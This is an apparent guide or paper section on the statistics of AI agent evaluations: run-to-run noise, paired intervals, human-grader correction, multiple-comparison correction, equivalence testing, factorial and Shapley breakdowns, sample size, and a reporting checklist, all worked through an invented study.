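An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent setup ten times on the 500 software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

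Those figures apply to that fixed set of 500 tasks, and more runs can't show whether the result would hold on other tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of two models that each always give the same answer to a given question, so rerunning them changes nothing. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The second still isn't reliably better, since another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

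Wang separates noise due to rerunning a model from noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons across many benchmarks, rerun noise was usually larger, so averaging several runs per task can narrow the interval considerably. If rerun noise made up half of the variance in the team's feedback contrast, averaging five runs of each arm would shrink the margin from 6.4 points to about 4.9.

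The analysis must average the repeated runs into one score per task and arm before pairing. Treating five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 tasks can make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows how few pairs may remain after this step. In a single run on five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054 on average, and its lead of 0.300 on one task accounted for more than that whole average. Three more runs per configuration improved the estimate for each task, but the analysis still had only five pairs.

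Miller calculates how much averaging several answers per question improves precision on a 198-question test, assuming evenly spread difficulty and a moderate correlation between the models. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. (The paper gives 7.5, but its stated assumptions yield 6.8.) Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the system under test.

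### People, related tasks and imperfect graders

The interval formula treats each task as independent evidence. But in the human arms, each analyst produced ten results, and some analysts may benefit from the agent far more than others. If three analysts account for most of the gain, the study provides better evidence about those three than about analysts in general.

As a simple check, the team can subtract each analyst's success rate alone from the same person's rate with the agent, then treat the 12 differences as the data. If they average 15 points with a standard deviation of 30, the 95% interval runs from −4 to 34 points. (With 12 people, the multiplier is 2.2 instead of 1.96.) This check ignores the pairing by task, so a statistical model with separate terms for people and tasks is better if someone on the team can fit one. Khosravi and Huo handled the same problem in their clinical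 comparison by grouping the errors by clinician.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. An agent may fail all ten questions about one spreadsheet because it misread one column. Miller's correction sums the deviations from the average difference within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, and divides the square root of that sum by n to get the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

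If the grader is a language model, the interval also leaves out the grader's bias. Arawjo shows that high agreement with people doesn't make it safe to run tests directly on the model's grades. The remedy is to have people grade a random part of the sample and use it to correct the whole:

corrected difference = model-graded difference on all tasks + (human-graded difference − model-graded difference on the shared tasks)

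Suppose the model grader finds a 10-point lead on all the tasks and also on the subset that people graded, where the people find a 6-point lead. The corrected lead is then 6 points. Its interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, and Arawjo's software does not calculate an interval from fewer than 15 human grades.

### Correcting for several claims

The team made four claims, so it had four chances of a false alarm. Holm's method limits the chance of even one to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

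The claim about people counts once, with the larger of its two p-values, because extension has to beat both baselines. The four p-values are 0.002, 0.004, 0.17 and 0.64. The first two are below their limits of 0.0125 and 0.0167, but the third is above its limit of 0.025, so only the gains from computing and from feedback remain statistically significant. A cautious team could widen its intervals to cover all four claims together, which would put the feedback gain at 1.9 to 18.1 points.

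The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it chose not to report. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by comparing every pair of models before it adjusts the p-values. Leaving comparisons out can make a large difference. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested whether adding components to an agent that already had tools made it worse, and reports that four of six comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. But the paper's table of repeated runs lists ten such comparisons, and only two remain significant when the correction is applied to all ten.

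### "No significant difference" is not equality

Blind refinement scored two points below repeated attempts, with an interval for the difference from −8.2 to 4.2. The data are consistent with both a loss of eight points, which would matter a great deal, and a gain of four, so it would be wrong to report that revising makes no difference.

To show that two arms are practically equal, the team must decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore. Suppose it chose five points in either direction. The standard equivalence test uses a 90% interval, and both ends must fall inside that margin. Here the interval runs from −7.2 to 3.2, so the team can't conclude that the arms differ or that they are practically equal. If the arms were truly equal and disagreed on 20% of tasks, the team would need about 685 tasks for an 80% chance of showing practical equality.

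*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such margins in advance and, as a safeguard, compares two samples from the same model. The team could do the same by running the repeated-attempts arm twice and analysing the two sets as if they were different arms. A clear difference between them would point to a fault in the study, such as a change of model version or a standard error that is too small. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

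### Breaking down the 30 points

The team can now replace its announcement with a breakdown of the 30-point gap between 40% and 70%. More computing added about 10 points, revising subtracted 2, the verifier's feedback added 10 and the analysts added 12.

The last step uses the 60-task subset, where the agent scored 58.3%, compared with 58.0% on the full set. That is why the unrounded steps add up to 29.7. The two scores are close here, but a random subset of 60 tasks could easily have been several points easier or harder than the full set. In that case, it would be safer to calculate every step on the 60 tasks, despite the wider intervals, or to report the machine and human results separately.

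Only the gains from computing and feedback are well established. The interval for the analysts' 12-point gain includes zero, and spending the same money on more computing might have produced some of that gain.

### Shares depend on the order

The breakdown added revision first and the verifier second. The team could equally have added the verifier first, since it also ran the selection arm. At the same budget, the four arms form a square:

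| | Verifier not used | Verifier used |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 50% (repeated attempts) | 55% (selection) |
| Revision | 48% (blind refinement) | 58% (refinement with feedback) |

The split of the gain from 50% to 58% depends on which component is added first. If revision is added first, as blind refinement, it contributes −2 points and the verifier then adds 10. If the verifier is added first, as selection, it contributes 5 points and revision then adds 3. Neither order is the correct one, but a team selling verifiers would prefer the first because it credits the verifier with 10 points rather than 5.

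A factorial design runs every combination of parts, so it can show how the parts affect each other. The verifier adds 10 points with revision and 5 without it. The difference between these gains, 5 points, is the interaction. This result is only suggestive because, if the two gains vary independently from task to task, the interval for the interaction runs from −3.7 to 13.7, which includes zero. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the verifier's average effect would take four times as many tasks.

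Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, found a much clearer interaction. Their agent translates mathematical statements into Lean. They tested all eight combinations of three aids on 400 theorems: feedback from the Lean compiler, a search tool for definitions, and drafts from a specialised model. Without the drafts, the results were:

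| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 19.75% | 33.00% |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | 62.00% |

Search appears to add 13.25 points when it is added first, but less than one point when it is added after compiler feedback. The two aids overlap, since the compiler's error messages also show when a definition doesn't exist. Removing one part at a time from the full agent, a common test, would make search look nearly useless, even though it is a good substitute when the compiler is missing. However, budgets weren't matched, because the version with no aids made a single call while the others ran in a loop. Part of the gain from adding aids may therefore come from extra computing.

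Some studies settle the order problem by averaging a part's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. In the team's study, the verifier's value is 7.5 points and revision's is 0.5, which add up to the 8-point gain from 50% to 58%. These shares are fair by one reasonable definition, but they can hide a component's effect in the particular agent a designer is building. Liu ran all 32 combinations of five agent components with a small Llama model. On HotpotQA, the component that asks the model to reflect on each step had a Shapley value close to zero, yet adding it to an agent with tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 (where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer). With a larger Llama model, in a single run of each setup, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441.

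Each added part doubles the number of combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studied four parts and ran 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no part's average effect could be confused with the interaction of two others. However, the interactions between pairs could not be separated from each other. A half-size design like this is sensible for finding out which parts matter before testing a promising pair properly.

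### How many tasks, and which arms to keep

The number of tasks needed depends on how often the arms disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ with a 5% test, when the arms disagree on a share r of tasks, the formula is:

n = 7.85 × (r − δ²) / δ²

The refinement arms disagreed on 22% of tasks. At that rate, detecting a difference of about 9 points takes 200 tasks, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 680. The human arms disagreed on about a third of tasks, so 60 tasks were enough to reliably detect only a gain of about 20 points or more. The team could have learned from a small pilot that 60 tasks would probably be too few to confirm a 12-point gain from the analysts.

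Online calculators can give the wrong sample size here because many assume unpaired arms. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, and the paired comparison needs 1,028 questions. A user who takes the figure for one arm from any of three common tools and applies the usual discount for correlated scores gets 515.

When money is short, a study can keep the single-run and agent-only arms because neither needs new runs. The selection arm can reuse eight of the ten stored attempts, so at 2,500 tokens per check it adds 20,000 tokens per task, a fifth of what a full arm uses.

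If the claim involves people, that leaves four arms to run in full: repeated attempts, the complete agent, human extension and human-only. Blind refinement is the first arm to drop. Without it, the team can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of feedback, but it can still tell whether the loop beats plain sampling and whether it beats selection, which uses the same verifier to choose among attempts. In this study the loop led selection by only 3 points, which could be noise. That uncertainty matters more to a buyer than how much of the gain came from revising and how much from feedback. If the claim concerns only the machine, both human arms can be dropped too, leaving two arms to run in full and the inexpensive checks.

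Cutting an arm is usually better than running every arm on too few tasks. The human arms also don't need equal numbers of tasks. Khosravi and Huo show that the harder of the two comparisons determines how many tasks a joint claim needs. If the true gains matched the observed ones, the team would need about 190 tasks to show that extension beats agent-only and about 125 to show that it beats human-only. These figures assume one-sided tests and give at least an 80% chance that both succeed. The team could therefore run extension on 190 tasks and human-only on a random 125 of them, which avoids 65 unaided attempts by analysts.

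### A reporting table for reviewers

The middle column shows what the invented team would write. A reviewer can ask for the same entries for any study and use the last column to decide what to question.

| Item | Entry in the worked study | Question the result if |
|---|---|---|
| Primary claims | Four, written before the first run | The headline comparison isn't among them |
| Tasks | 200, with 60 drawn at random for people | Arms ran on different tasks, or someone chose the subset after seeing scores |
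| Budget | 100,000 tokens per task, checks included, plus each arm's average use | Only the caps appear |
| Verifier and grader | Separate, with the verifier frozen | The grader stopped a run or picked an answer |
| Unanswered tasks | None; every arm answered every task | Arms have different coverage, and the study doesn't compare them at equal coverage |
| Discordant tasks | Feedback against blind refinement: 32 and 12 | The study gives only the two averages |
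| Difference and interval | +10 points, 3.6 to 16.4 | Each arm has an interval but the difference doesn't |
| Runs | One per task in each arm | The analysis counts repeats as extra tasks |
| People | 12 analysts, five tasks each way | The analysis ignores who did which task |
| Multiple comparisons | Holm's method over four claims; two survive | The number of comparisons made is unknown |
| Claims of equality | None; a five-point margin wasn't met | A large p-value is the only evidence |
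| Breakdown of the gain | Computing +10, revising −2, feedback +10, person +12, in that order | The shares come without an order, or mix task sets without a warning |
| Human contribution | +15 over human-only (borderline), +11.7 over agent-only (not established) | One of the two baselines is missing |
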